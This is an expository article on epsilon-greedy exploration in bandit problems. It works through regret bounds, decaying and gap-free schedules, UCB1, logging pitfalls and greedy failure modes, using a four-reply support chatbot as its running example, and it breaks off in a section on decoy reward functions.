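# Epsilon-greedy exploration on live users, its regret bounds and its risks

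## What epsilon-greedy does when its environment is people

Epsilon-greedy, usually written ε-greedy, is a rule for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of options when nobody knows in advance which works best. Most of the time it picks the option with the best results so far, but with a small probability, ε, it picks one at random. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) attributes the rule's wide use to its simplicity.

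Epsilon-greedy addresses the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. The gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it, and each play on a poor machine uses a turn that could have gone to a better one. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the subject to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were meant to yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Later applications include page layouts, search results, prices and advertisements. In most of these, a person takes the place of the slot machine, and the payout depends on how that person reacts.

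### Four opening replies

Suppose a support chatbot opens each conversation with one of four replies. Reply A satisfies 80% of the users who receive it, and replies B, C and D satisfy 70% each. The operator doesn't know these percentages. The chatbot will hold 1,000,000 conversations, and at the end of each one the user marks the opening reply as helpful or not.

In bandit theory, each reply is called an arm. After each choice, the learner (the program that chooses) receives a reward of 1 if the user marks the reply helpful and 0 if not. An arm's gap is the best arm's average reward minus its own, so B, C and D each have a gap of 0.1. The horizon, T, is the total number of choices counted, here a million.

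ε-greedy handles the conversations as follows.

1. For each reply, keep a count of how often the chatbot has used it and the average reward it has earned.
2. When a conversation begins, use the reply with the highest average with probability 1 − ε. This is the greedy choice.
3. With the remaining probability ε, ignore the averages and draw one of the four replies, each with the same chance.
4. When the user's verdict arrives, update the average of the reply that the chatbot used. The other three averages stay as they were.

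The draw in step 3 covers all four replies, including the one currently ahead. With K arms, exploration therefore picks each arm with probability ε/K, and the leading arm has a total probability of 1 − ε + ε/K. If ε is 0.1 and reply A leads, the chatbot serves A in 92.5% of conversations and each of the others in 2.5%, so 7.5% of users receive a reply other than A.

Exploration in ε-greedy differs from the random sampling that chatbots use to generate text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every word fragment) and usually draws from that distribution, so the same question can get differently worded answers. High-probability continuations come up often, and absurd ones hardly ever. The exploratory draw of ε-greedy is uniform over a short list, regardless of what the learner already knows. If the operator added a fifth reply that satisfied only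 10% of users, the rule would go on exploring it as often as the replies that satisfy 70%. ε-greedy varies the output in order to measure the alternatives, whereas word sampling varies it whether or not anything learns from the result. One chatbot can do both at once, with ε-greedy selecting the type of opening and a language model wording it.

### Why a learner that never explores can fail

Setting ε to zero would spare users the random replies, but a short run of bad luck can then make the chatbot permanently stop using a good reply. Suppose the chatbot tries each reply once and afterwards always uses the one with the highest average. The first user gets reply A, which satisfies 80% of users, but this user is among the other 20% and marks it unhelpful. The next three users get B, C and D, and at least one of them is satisfied. Reply A now has an average of 0 and some other reply has an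 average of 1, so the chatbot never uses A again.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that a greedy learner never gets out of this position. A's average can change only if the chatbot uses A again. But a reply with even one success keeps an average above zero however many failures follow, so some reply always ranks above A and the chatbot never goes back to it.

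In the four-reply example, this happens in about 19% of deployments, because A fails its single trial with probability 0.2 and at least one of the other three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973. The greedy chatbot then discards its best reply after trying it once and uses 70% replies for the rest of the million, resulting in about 100,000 fewer satisfied users.

A longer trial period helps only partly. With five trials of each reply, the chance that A fails all five is only 0.03%. But A can also get stuck with an average above zero. About 6% of the time, it satisfies two or fewer of its first five users, which leaves it with an average of 0.4 or less. The greedy chatbot would then return to A only if the averages of all three rivals fell that low, which is unlikely for replies that satisfy 70% of users. Liang and colleagues show that for any fixed exploration schedule that ends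 after a set number of trials, there is some set of arms on which the expected loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices. A longer schedule makes an unlucky start rarer, but nothing later corrects one that does happen.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give an even smaller example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. One option always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. After one trial of each, a greedy learner gets stuck on the worse option with probability ¼. They attribute this to partial feedback, meaning that the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. If the learner saw every option's reward in every round, the greedy strategy would do well.

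In some real problems, the learner can find out what its other options would have earned. An investor who buys one stock can look up what all the others did that day. A warehouse manager who knows the day's demand can calculate what a larger or smaller order would have earned. Liang and colleagues' main result is that exploration is unnecessary in a broad class of such problems, where the learner's choices don't affect the uncertainty and it can work out how any other choice would have done under the same conditions. They note that purely greedy methods have a long record of success in inventory control and energy storage. The argument for exploring therefore applies only where nobody can calculate what the other option would have done. A person's reaction to a reply they never saw is a clear case.

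With ε at 0.1, the algorithm can recover from bad luck at the start. It picks reply A at random about once in 40 conversations, whatever A's average, so after 10,000 conversations A has had about 250 exploratory trials. An average over 250 users typically differs from the true 80% by two or three percentage points, well below the gap of ten, so A will very probably have taken the lead. Foster and Rakhlin's regret proof for ε-greedy relies on the same count, which is that exploration alone has tried each arm about εt/K times by round t.

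### What regret counts

Exploration has a price, and bandit theory measures it as regret: the total expected reward that a learner loses by not always choosing the best arm. In the notation of Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, the gap of arm j is Δⱼ and the number of times the learner has chosen it is Tⱼ. The regret is then

Regret = Σⱼ Δⱼ × E[Tⱼ],

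where E stands for the expected value. For the chatbot this comes to 0.1 times the expected number of conversations that open with B, C or D. A chatbot that always used A would satisfy 800,000 users on average and have zero regret. One that chose at random throughout would satisfy 725,000, a regret of 75,000. If ε-greedy with ε at 0.1 had A in the lead from the first conversation, exploration would still send 75,000 users to the other three replies, and the regret would be 7,500.

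Regret measures expected loss, regardless of how each user reacts. Serving reply A adds nothing even if the user finds it useless, since the best available policy would have served the same reply, while reply C adds 0.1 however much the user likes it. Regret is also cumulative, so a learner that identifies the best arm quickly but serves many poor replies on the way can have higher regret than a slower one that serves fewer. Foster and Rakhlin consider this a good fit for medicine, where the quality of every treatment matters, not just the last.

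The example also assumes that the four percentages never change. Bandit theory calls such an environment stationary, meaning that each arm's average reward stays the same regardless of the time or the learner's earlier choices. This assumption is much less plausible for people than for a slot machine. Auer and colleagues point out that their main theorems, including the one for ε-greedy, hold under a slightly weaker condition than full independence between rewards. They assume only that an arm's expected next reward equals its long-run average, whatever rewards the arm has given so far. Returning users who tire of reply A after the third time would violate even this weaker condition.

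### The loop of a deployed learner

In a textbook, the reward arrives immediately and the learner updates before the next choice. A live service has to build the system that gets rewards to the learner, and the details of that system affect what the averages mean. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which runs a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. One of its early applications, similar to the chatbot example, chose which potential solution to show in answer to a technical support query, with a penalty whenever the customer asked for a human. The results were still too preliminary to report in the paper.

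In the chatbot, the loop begins when a user arrives. The system may first record some context, such as the product the user is asking about. A bandit that uses such context to choose is called a contextual bandit. The system then picks a reply and, as it serves it, logs the context, the reply and the propensity, which is the system's probability of choosing that reply. Later it observes the user's verdict and adds it to the record. A training program updates the estimates from the completed records, and the system deploys the new version, which chooses replies for the next users.

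The propensity matters because exploration produces lopsided data. While A leads, the log holds 37 conversations that opened with A for every one that opened with B. Someone who knows that B had a 2.5% chance of appearing can count each B record as 40 conversations to estimate how a chatbot that always used B would have done. The system has to log the propensity when it chooses a reply, because the propensity changes whenever another reply takes the lead. For example, A's propensity drops from 92.5% to 2.5% when B overtakes it.

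Logging errors can make performance estimates very inaccurate. A common error occurs when an editor or a business rule replaces the system's choice, but the log records the replacement with the original choice's probability. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by overriding 10% of the choices in a day of news-site data. The performance estimates from training and testing then differed by a factor of three. With correct data, they agreed to within 5%.

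Delayed feedback causes a subtler problem. If satisfied users press a button at once and dissatisfied ones take an hour to complain, a learner that updates on whatever feedback has arrived will overrate its replies, especially those that draw quick approval. The Decision Service waits for a fixed period after every choice before it releases the record for training. If no feedback has arrived by then, it fills in a default reward, such as 0. This default is sensible for clicks, but for the chatbot it would count a user who got what they needed and closed the window the same as one who gave up.

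### Two questions

Auer and colleagues show that epsilon-greedy's regret grows in proportion to the number of conversations if ε stays constant, but only logarithmically if ε shrinks at a suitable rate. Both guarantees assume that each arm's average reward stays fixed, and it is not obvious how much of them still holds when users change their tastes or react to what the system did earlier.

The second question is whether "loss" captures what happens to the person who receives the exploratory reply. In the running example, 75,000 people get a reply that is worse on average so that the system can keep checking its estimates, and the theory counts this as 7,500 fewer satisfied users. The figure would be the same whether all 7,500 simply rephrased the question or some were in distress and stopped asking for help. The theorems usually assume rewards between 0 and 1. A designer could in principle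 reserve the bottom of that scale for serious harm, but a helpful/unhelpful button records only two values and can't separate serious harm from an ordinary unhelpful reply.

Researchers who build these systems have raised the second question too. Sarah Bird, one of the developers of the Decision Service, is the first author of *Exploring or Exploiting?*, a workshop paper with Barocas and colleagues on the ethics of systems that experiment on users autonomously. The paper notes that computer scientists have experimented on users at large scale before, but that the experimentation is now becoming autonomous. It calls the resulting social and ethical questions urgent because they involve infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transportation.

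## Regret bounds when average rewards stay fixed

ε-greedy loses reward in two ways. Some random draws land on a worse arm, and some greedy choices pick a worse arm because the estimates are still wrong. The two costs pull against each other, since more random draws mean better estimates, and every regret bound for ε-greedy comes from limiting both at once. The bounds below assume stationary rewards, so the chatbot's reply A satisfies 80% of users throughout and replies B, C and D satisfy 70%.

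### Constant ε

If ε never changes, the random draws alone make regret grow in proportion to T. The expected loss of a random draw is the average gap, Δ̄, which is the sum of all the gaps divided by K (the best arm's gap is 0), and the learner makes such a draw with probability ε in every round. A greedy choice can't have a negative expected loss. Adding up T rounds gives

Regret ≥ ε × Δ̄ × T.

With rewards between 0 and 1, regret also can't exceed T, so it grows linearly. For the chatbot, Δ̄ is 0.3/4, or 0.075. At ε = 0.1, exploration loses one satisfied user in every 133 conversations. That is 7,500 in the first million conversations and another 7,500 in the second million, even though it is clear by then that A is best.

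With a smaller ε, the loss grows more slowly but still linearly. With ε at 0.01, the loss from exploration would be only 750 users per million. But each reply would get only about 25 random trials in the first 10,000 conversations, and it would take about ten times as long to detect that a poor reply had taken the lead.

With a constant ε, the number of random trials of each arm grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the chance that a worse arm still ranks first shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. The expected number of wrong greedy choices is therefore finite, even over an endless run. Almost all of the long-run regret comes from random draws that no longer provide useful information.

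### The least a learner can lose

Some regret is unavoidable, and in 1985 Lai and Robbins worked out how much. As Auer and colleagues restate the result, a learner must choose each worse arm j at least about

E[Tⱼ] ≥ ln T / D(pⱼ‖p\*)

times when T is large. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions of arm j and the best arm. It measures how much evidence one trial of arm j gives, on average, that its rewards don't come from the best arm's distribution. The logarithm appears because a wrong verdict on an arm can cost something in every remaining round, so the learner has to push the probability of a wrong verdict down to about 1/T. Each trial multiplies that probability by a roughly constant factor, so the number of trials needed grows with ln T.

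The bound applies to learners that do well whatever the arms' average rewards are. A chatbot that always used reply A would have zero regret in this example, but it would do badly wherever another reply was better.

When every reward is 0 or 1, D equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p is the worse arm's success rate and q is the best arm's. For success rates of 70% and 80%, D is 0.028. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so a good learner would use each of B, C and D about 490 times and lose about 147 satisfied users in total. The theorem holds only in the limit, so 147 is a benchmark for a million conversations, not a strict minimum. A constant ε of 0.1 loses about 50 times as many satisfied users.

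### How a shrinking ε reaches the logarithm

To get from linear to logarithmic regret, ε has to shrink as the estimates improve. Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (1998), in *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, came close with variants of ε-greedy whose regret is at most a + b log T + c log² T, for constants a, b and c. Four years later, together with Auer, they removed the squared logarithm. Their schedule explores in round t with probability

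ε_t = min{1, cK/(d²t)}.

Here c is a positive constant chosen by the designer, and d is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. The learner explores in every round until cK/d², after which ε falls in proportion to 1/t. With c = 6 and d = 0.1, the chatbot would choose its first 2,400 replies at random. It would explore 10% of the time by conversation 24,000 and 0.24% by the millionth.

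Theorem 3 in the 2002 paper bounds the probability that this rule picks a given worse arm in round t. For large enough c, the bound is c/(d²t) plus terms that shrink faster than 1/t.

1. Count the random draws. By round t, the learner has drawn each arm at random (ε₁ + … + ε_t)/K times on average. Let x be half that number. By a standard inequality due to Bernstein, the actual count is x or lower with probability at most e^(−x/5). The rewards have no influence on these draws, so an unlucky start can't stop them.
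2. Bound the estimation error. The greedy choice can fall on worse arm j only if the estimate for j is too high by at least half the gap, or the estimate for the best arm is too low by at least half the gap. After m trials, each of these errors has a probability of at most e^(−mΔⱼ²/2).
3. Put the schedule into the first two steps. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/t is roughly ln t, so the number of random trials per arm grows like (c/d²) ln t. With half that many trials, the error probability in step 2 becomes a power of t, namely t^(−cΔⱼ²/(4d²)). Since d is no larger than Δⱼ, this is at most t^(−c/4), which shrinks faster than 1/t whenever c is above 4.
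4. Add up the rounds. The largest remaining term is the chance of picking arm j at random, ε_t/K, which equals c/(d²t). Summing 1/t up to round T gives ln T again, so the learner picks arm j about (c/d²) ln T times, and the total regret is about (c/d²) ln T times the sum of the gaps.

Two details in the published version need correcting, though neither affects the bound's logarithmic growth. Auer and colleagues state the theorem for all rounds from cK/d onward, but their proof covers only rounds from cK/d² onward, when ε begins to fall. For the chatbot, the stated range starts at conversation 240 and the proven range at conversation 2,400. They also lose a factor of ½ when they add up the random draws. They suggest that c > 5 is large enough, but with the factor restored, c > 10 is safe for every d. For the chatbot, c = 6 is still enough because d is small.

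The theorem limits the loss in each round as well as the total. Auer and colleagues note that this is a stronger result than they prove for their other algorithms. At the millionth conversation, the leading term puts the probability of choosing each poor reply at 0.06%.

### The price of not knowing the gap

The schedule requires a value for d, which is a serious practical weakness. To set d, the operator needs a lower bound on the difference between the success rates of the best reply and the runner-up, but the chatbot is exploring because nobody knows those rates.

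Setting d below the true smallest gap is safe but increases regret. The leading term grows with 1/d², so halving d quadruples it. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls this dependence on d suboptimal and adds that performance degrades quickly unless d is close to the true smallest gap. Auer and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in their simulations.

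If d is too high, the third step of the proof fails, and the proof no longer guarantees logarithmic regret. For example, if the operator guesses 0.2 when the true gap is 0.1, exploration adds little regret, but the error probability shrinks only like t^(−0.375), and the sum of these errors can grow roughly like T^0.63.

A slower schedule avoids the problem. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* sets

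ε_t = (K ln t / t)^(1/3)

and proves that the regret after t rounds is at most of order t^(2/3) × (K ln t)^(1/3), whatever the gaps are. With eight times as many conversations, this bound becomes slightly more than four times as large.

The exponent ⅔ comes from balancing the two costs, which Foster and Rakhlin do for a known horizon T and an ε that stays the same throughout the run. The random draws cost at most εT in total. By round t, each arm has had about εt/K random trials, so its estimate is off by at most about √(K ln T/(εt)). A greedy choice can lose at most twice the largest such error. Since the sum of 1/√t up to round T is about 2√T, the greedy choices lose on the order of √(KT ln T/ε) altogether. Ignoring constants,

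Regret ≤ εT + √(KT ln T/ε).

A larger ε raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when ε is (K ln T/T)^(1/3), which makes both of order T^(2/3), up to the factor in K and ln T. Slivkins's schedule replaces T with the current round t, so the operator doesn't need to know the horizon in advance. The argument doesn't use the gap, because when two replies are too similar to tell apart, choosing the worse one adds little regret.

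Without knowledge of the gap, no other schedule can improve on the exponent ⅔ for every set of arms. If a schedule makes N random draws between two arms and one arm is far worse, the draws add about N to the regret. If the arms differ by only about 1/√N, then N draws are too few to distinguish them reliably, and following the wrong one for the whole run adds about T/√N. Raising N increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the best compromise is to set N to about T^(2/3), which makes both losses about T^(2/3). *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) gives the general rule that a learner can do better only if it adapts its exploration to the rewards it observes, which ε-greedy with a preset schedule doesn't do. Auer and colleagues' schedule avoids this limit because d sets in advance how small a difference it has to detect.

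With three or more arms, even knowing the right gap doesn't always help. In *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020) report that for exploration schedules of the form c/t with the best c, worst-case regret is about √T for two arms but about T^(2/3) for more. With a third arm, one problem can contain both two nearly tied arms and a much worse one. The learner then needs many uniform draws to tell the nearly tied arms apart, and a third of those draws go to the much worse arm.

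Pacchiano and colleagues also show how to tune c without knowing the gap. They run several copies of ε-greedy with c set to 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a master algorithm learns which copy to use. This achieves the same two rates, up to logarithmic factors. But they prove that, in general, no master algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √T, even if its best copy has logarithmic regret, so trying several guesses for the gap is not as good as knowing it.

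### UCB1, which needs no gap

An algorithm that adapts its exploration to the rewards can have logarithmic regret without being told d. The same 2002 paper introduced UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"). In round t, it picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / number of times chosen).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an arm the learner has rarely tried, shrinks with every trial, and grows slowly while the arm is unused. The learner therefore eventually retries a reply that scored poorly at first by chance, without any random draws.

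Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1's regret after T rounds is at most

8 × Σ (ln T/Δⱼ) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δⱼ,

where the sums run over the worse arms. Once UCB1 has chosen arm j about 8 ln T/Δⱼ² times, its bonus is no more than half the gap. It can then choose j again only if one of the averages strays further from the truth than its bonus allows, and the bonus is large enough to make this very rare. For the chatbot, the bound comes to about 3,320 fewer satisfied users over a million conversations. This figure covers every kind of loss and is an upper limit, so the actual loss would typically be lower.

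UCB1's advantage is greatest when the options differ widely in quality. If the chatbot also had the fifth reply, which satisfies only 10% of users, UCB1 would use it at most about 230 times in a million conversations. ε-greedy would use it about 20,000 times with ε fixed at 0.1, and about 4,100 times with Auer and colleagues' schedule (c = 6, d = 0.1). A few dozen trials would have been enough to rule this reply out, but the schedule has to reduce exploration slowly enough to distinguish a reply that satisfies 80% of users from one that satisfies 70%.

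UCB1 also does better in the worst case. Foster and Rakhlin prove that an algorithm of this type has regret of at most order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, on any set of arms. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some set of arms.

### What the schedules cost over a million conversations

The table shows how much reward the four-reply chatbot would lose to random exploration alone under each schedule. The loss is the expected number of exploratory draws times the average gap of 0.075.

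| Schedule | ε at the millionth conversation | Exploratory draws | Satisfied users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 0.1 | 10% | 100,000 | 7,500 |
| Decay with c = 6, d = 0.1 | 0.24% | 16,900 | 1,270 |
| Decay with c = 6, d = 0.01 | 24% | 582,500 | 43,700 |
| Gap-free, (K ln t/t)^(1/3) | 3.8% | 54,900 | 4,100 |

In the second row, the chatbot makes 2,400 random choices at the start and about 14,500 more over the rest of the run, which is 2,400 × ln(1,000,000/2,400). In the third row, d is ten times smaller, so the initial phase is a hundred times longer. The chatbot chooses at random for its first 240,000 conversations, and at the end of the million it still explores more than twice as often as the fixed rule.

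Wrong greedy choices would add to these figures. Under the two decay schedules they add almost nothing, because each reply has been tried at least about 600 times before the first greedy choice. By then, the estimated difference between two replies is typically off by 2.5 percentage points, while the true difference is ten points, and the chance that any other reply ranks above A is below one in 10,000. The fixed and gap-free rules start making greedy choices almost immediately, so they would lose some more users early on.

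A schedule with logarithmic regret eventually wins, but it can take a long time. Even with the correct d, the decaying schedule needs about 117,000 conversations before it has made fewer exploratory draws than the fixed rule. At 10,000 conversations, its exploration has left about 440 users worse off, compared with 75 for the fixed rule. The gap-free schedule overtakes the fixed rule at around 140,000 conversations. With d at 0.01, the decaying schedule needs about 11.7 million conversations to overtake the fixed rule and roughly 160 million to catch up with the gap-free schedule, even though the gap-free schedule's regret is not logarithmic.

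The growth rate is therefore a poor guide for a service that expects a few thousand conversations, where a small fixed ε may well produce less regret than a schedule whose regret grows more slowly in the long run. An operator with millions of users and a reasonable estimate of the smallest difference worth detecting has good reason to let ε decay. Without an estimate of the gap, the gap-free schedule is safer, since a bad guess at d can make regret ten times as large. A common reason for keeping ε constant is that users may change, but *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that a single breakpoint can make regret at least T/8 for every fixed ε.

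### When the best reply depends on the user

In a contextual bandit, the best reply can differ between users. It might be a link to the manual for experienced customers and a step-by-step guide for new ones. Few users share the same context, so the learner can't keep a separate average for each context. It needs a model that predicts the reward from the context and the reply.

Foster and Rakhlin treat this model as a replaceable part, which they call an online regression oracle. Before each round, the oracle supplies a prediction function based on the data so far. ε-greedy then picks the reply with the highest predicted reward, or a random reply with probability ε. The only requirement is that the oracle's squared prediction errors, added up over the run, stay below some limit E. The regret is then at most of order

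K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × E^(1/3).

The proof follows the same pattern as before. The oracle's guarantee covers its errors on the replies that the chatbot served, while the loss from a greedy choice depends on its errors on the greedy reply and the best reply. Exploration gives every reply a probability of at least ε/K in every round, so a large error on the best reply would soon add to the oracle's total error. The greedy choices then lose at most about √(KTE/ε) and the random draws at most εT. Choosing ε to balance these losses again gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3).

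The bound holds for any sequence of users, even one that an adversary has arranged, provided the true relation between context, reply and average reward is among the oracle's candidate models. If the set of models is finite, E can be as small as the logarithm of their number, so a million models multiply the regret bound by only about 2.4. Foster and Rakhlin also show that regret grows only as √T under a different exploration rule, which gives a reply less probability the further its predicted reward falls below the highest prediction. They attribute ε-greedy's worse rate to the probability it keeps giving to clearly inferior replies.

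Chen, Lu and Song (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making*, report a rate close to √T for ε-greedy itself. They study two arms whose average rewards are linear functions of the context, and with ε_t proportional to (log t)/√t, their regret is of order √T × log T. Arya and Sriperumbudur (2023), in *Kernel ε-Greedy for Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates*, allow curved relationships between context and reward. They obtain T^(2/3) when finitely many parameters can describe the curves, and call this rate optimal for ε-greedy in contextual bandits. For more complex curves, their bound grows at least as fast as T^(4/5).

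The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume a margin condition, which limits how many users are nearly indifferent between the two replies. Formally, the probability that a user's gap lies between 0 and ℓ is at most Cℓ, for some constant C and every positive ℓ. The condition excludes exact ties, since a wrong choice there adds no regret. When Arya and Sriperumbudur add the same condition, for two arms and a finite number of parameters, they also get a rate arbitrarily close to √T, so linearity doesn't explain the difference between the two rates.

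A rough calculation shows why near-ties matter. Suppose the model's predictions are off by about e. Without the margin condition, every user might have a gap of about e, so the chatbot could choose wrongly for a large share of them and lose about e per conversation. Under the condition, only a fraction of users proportional to e have a gap that small. The chatbot can choose wrongly only for them, and it loses about e each time, so the average loss per conversation is proportional to e². Since e² shrinks like 1/(εt), the greedy choices lose about (ln T)/ε over the run instead of √(T/ε). Balancing this against the exploration loss of about εT gives an ε of about 1/√T and, apart from logarithms, a regret of about √T.

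Data are needed to tell whether the condition holds for real users. It would fail if, for example, a third of the chatbot's users had a gap of about one percentage point and the gaps within that group clustered ever more tightly around zero. The T^(2/3) bound would then still apply, but the √T bound would not.

Arya and Sriperumbudur state that ε-greedy can't beat T^(2/3), citing a theorem by Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. But that theorem is an upper bound, so it can't rule out regret that grows more slowly. The trade-off between a near-tie and a terrible arm better supports the limit. Arya and Sriperumbudur also describe their √T result as almost optimal, but Chen and colleagues point to a method by Goldenshluger and Zeevi that achieves regret of order log t by exploring at predetermined times.

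Chen and colleagues' rate depends on the linear model being correct. They note that if it isn't, the regret grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. Even the best linear rule then gives some users the wrong reply, no matter how much data is collected.

### Cheap exploration, poor estimates

Besides satisfying users, an operator may want to learn from the chatbot's data how much worse reply B is, or whether a user's experience with the product affects which reply works. Chen and colleagues show that a schedule that keeps regret low is bad for answering such questions. Under their assumptions, regret is of the same order as the sum of all the exploration probabilities, so a fast decay keeps it low. But their proof that the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones requires t × ε_t² to grow without limit, so ε must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. They recommend decaying ε as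 fast as this condition allows, for example as t^(−0.499). Auer and colleagues' schedule, with ε proportional to 1/t, decays too fast to meet the condition.

The four-reply example shows the size of the trade-off even without any context. After a million conversations, a fixed ε of 0.1 produces about 25,000 random trials of reply B, enough to measure its 70% success rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The decaying schedule with d = 0.1 produces about 4,200, for a standard error of 0.7 points. The fixed rule's estimate is about 2.4 times as precise, but the rule loses six times as many satisfied users. Whether the extra precision justifies disappointing 6,200 more users depends on how the operator plans to use it, and regret doesn't count that benefit.

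UCB1 makes such measurements even harder. It chooses deterministically, so the logged propensity of each reply is either 1 or 0, and nobody can reweight the records to estimate how another policy would have done. Chen and colleagues say they study randomized rules partly because these make statistical analysis easier.

There is more reason to keep exploring if the linear model is wrong. A greedy rule shows each reply mainly to the users for whom it predicts success, and a straight line fitted to those users can differ from the line that best fits everyone. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each record by the inverse of its propensity. But when ε has fallen to 0.24%, reply B has a propensity of 0.06%, and a single B record counts as about 1,700 conversations, compared with 40 under the fixed rule. A few unusual users could then change the estimate substantially. The corrected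 method therefore requires ε to stay above some positive level forever, so an operator who doesn't trust the model has to accept regret from exploration that grows in proportion to T.

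## Theorems on exploring less

In a contextual bandit, differences between users can provide the data that ε-greedy gets from random replies. If the best-looking reply varies from user to user, a purely greedy learner still tries several replies while giving each user the one with the highest predicted success rate. The theorems below give conditions under which this is enough, and ways to limit exploration when it isn't. They all assume fixed average rewards.

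### When users differ enough

Suppose the chatbot chooses between a link to the manual and a step-by-step guide. It describes each user by a list of numbers, X, and predicts each reply's reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, with separate weights for each reply. If u is the difference between the two sets of estimated weights, users with a positive X·u get the manual and the rest get the guide. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, ask when this greedy rule collects enough data on both replies. Their main condition is covariate diversity (a covariate is a feature of the user). It requires that for every possible u,

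λ_min( E[ XXᵀ × 1{X·u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀,

where λ₀ is a positive constant. The factor 1{X·u ≥ 0} equals 1 for users on one side of the dividing line and 0 for the others. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how widely the remaining users' features spread around zero in the direction where they spread least. Any straight cut through the origin must therefore leave varied users on both sides, even if the cut comes from badly wrong estimates.

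If no user's X is longer than x_max, each reply then goes to at least a share λ₀/x_max² of users on average, whatever the current estimates. These users also differ enough for a regression to separate the effects of their features, so the errors in both sets of weights shrink like 1/√t, as they would under random assignment. Bastani and colleagues also assume the margin condition on near-ties, so the loss per user is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks like 1/t, and the total regret is of order log T. No algorithm's regret can grow more slowly in this setting. Chen and colleagues' rate for ε-greedy is close to √T, so here the random draws add more regret than they prevent.

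The theorem covers only two replies, and its condition excludes a common kind of model. Many regressions include an intercept, a feature that equals 1 for every user and lets one reply be better for everyone. With an intercept, a cut can put every user on the same side, so they all get the same reply and the other gets no data. The four-reply chatbot is an extreme case, since reply A is best for everyone and no feature of the user matters. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) calls the condition strong and notes that it makes each of two arms the better one for a constant fraction of users.

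An operator may not know in advance whether the condition holds. Bastani and colleagues also prove that the greedy rule can succeed without it, with a probability that tends to be higher when rewards are less noisy, arms are fewer and gaps are wider. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploring and begins to explore only if the data look too thin. After the first t₀ users, it sums XXᵀ over the users who received each reply. If the smallest eigenvalue of any reply's sum falls below λ₀t/4, it switches permanently to an algorithm that explores. Greedy-First's regret is of order log T with or without covariate diversity. With two arms and covariate diversity, the chance that it ever switches shrinks exponentially as t₀ grows.

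In simulations with two arms, three features and 10,000 users, Greedy-First never switched in 1,000 runs when the features were diverse. When Bastani and colleagues added an intercept, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs under one way of drawing the arms' true weights and in 139 under another. The purely greedy rule had linear regret in both settings, and Greedy-First had the lowest regret of the algorithms compared.

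The switching test measures only how varied each reply's users are, so it can trigger even when the greedy choice is right. It always triggers if some reply is worse for everyone, because a good learner has to stop using that reply and then collects no more data on it. In the four-reply example, Greedy-First would therefore always end up exploring, unless the operator responded to the trigger by dropping the reply. The test also can't detect a wrong model, because users can be as varied as the condition requires even when their reactions don't follow a weighted sum.

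Raghavan and colleagues use a different assumption, taken from smoothed analysis, which studies problems with a little random noise added. In their model, each reply has its own features in each conversation, one set of weights applies to all replies, and small Gaussian noise shifts every feature. Trying one reply therefore gives information about the others, and the same reply may be best in every conversation. They prove that a greedy learner that updates in batches matches the Bayesian regret (regret averaged over a prior distribution for the weights) of any other algorithm on the same problem, up to powers of log T. In the proof, the noise makes the greedy learner's data rich enough to simulate any other algorithm at a slower pace. After t rounds, the greedy learner has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after t/Y rounds, for some factor Y, so its choice is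 at least as good.

If the noise is independent across replies, the greedy learner's regret grows no faster than T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the same noise shifts the features of every reply, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √T. The T^(1/3) bound weakens as the noise shrinks. It also requires noise in every feature, so a yes/no feature, such as whether the user has a paid account, doesn't fit the model.

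### Decoys

A greedy learner can get stuck when all its observations also fit a false account of the rewards. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, turn this idea into an exact criterion. They start with a learner that knows a finite list of reward functions, each assigning an average reward to every arm, but doesn't know which function is true. A decoy is a false function whose best arm is not the true best arm, but which assigns its own best arm the correct average reward.

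For the chatbot, one decoy is a function under which reply B satisfies 70% of users and A, C and D satisfy 60% each. Suppose the first few trials of A, C and D happen to go badly enough to fit this function. The greedy chatbot then uses B, and B satisfies 70% of users, as the decoy predicts. More trials of B can't reveal the error, because the decoy is wrong only about the replies the chatbot no longer uses.

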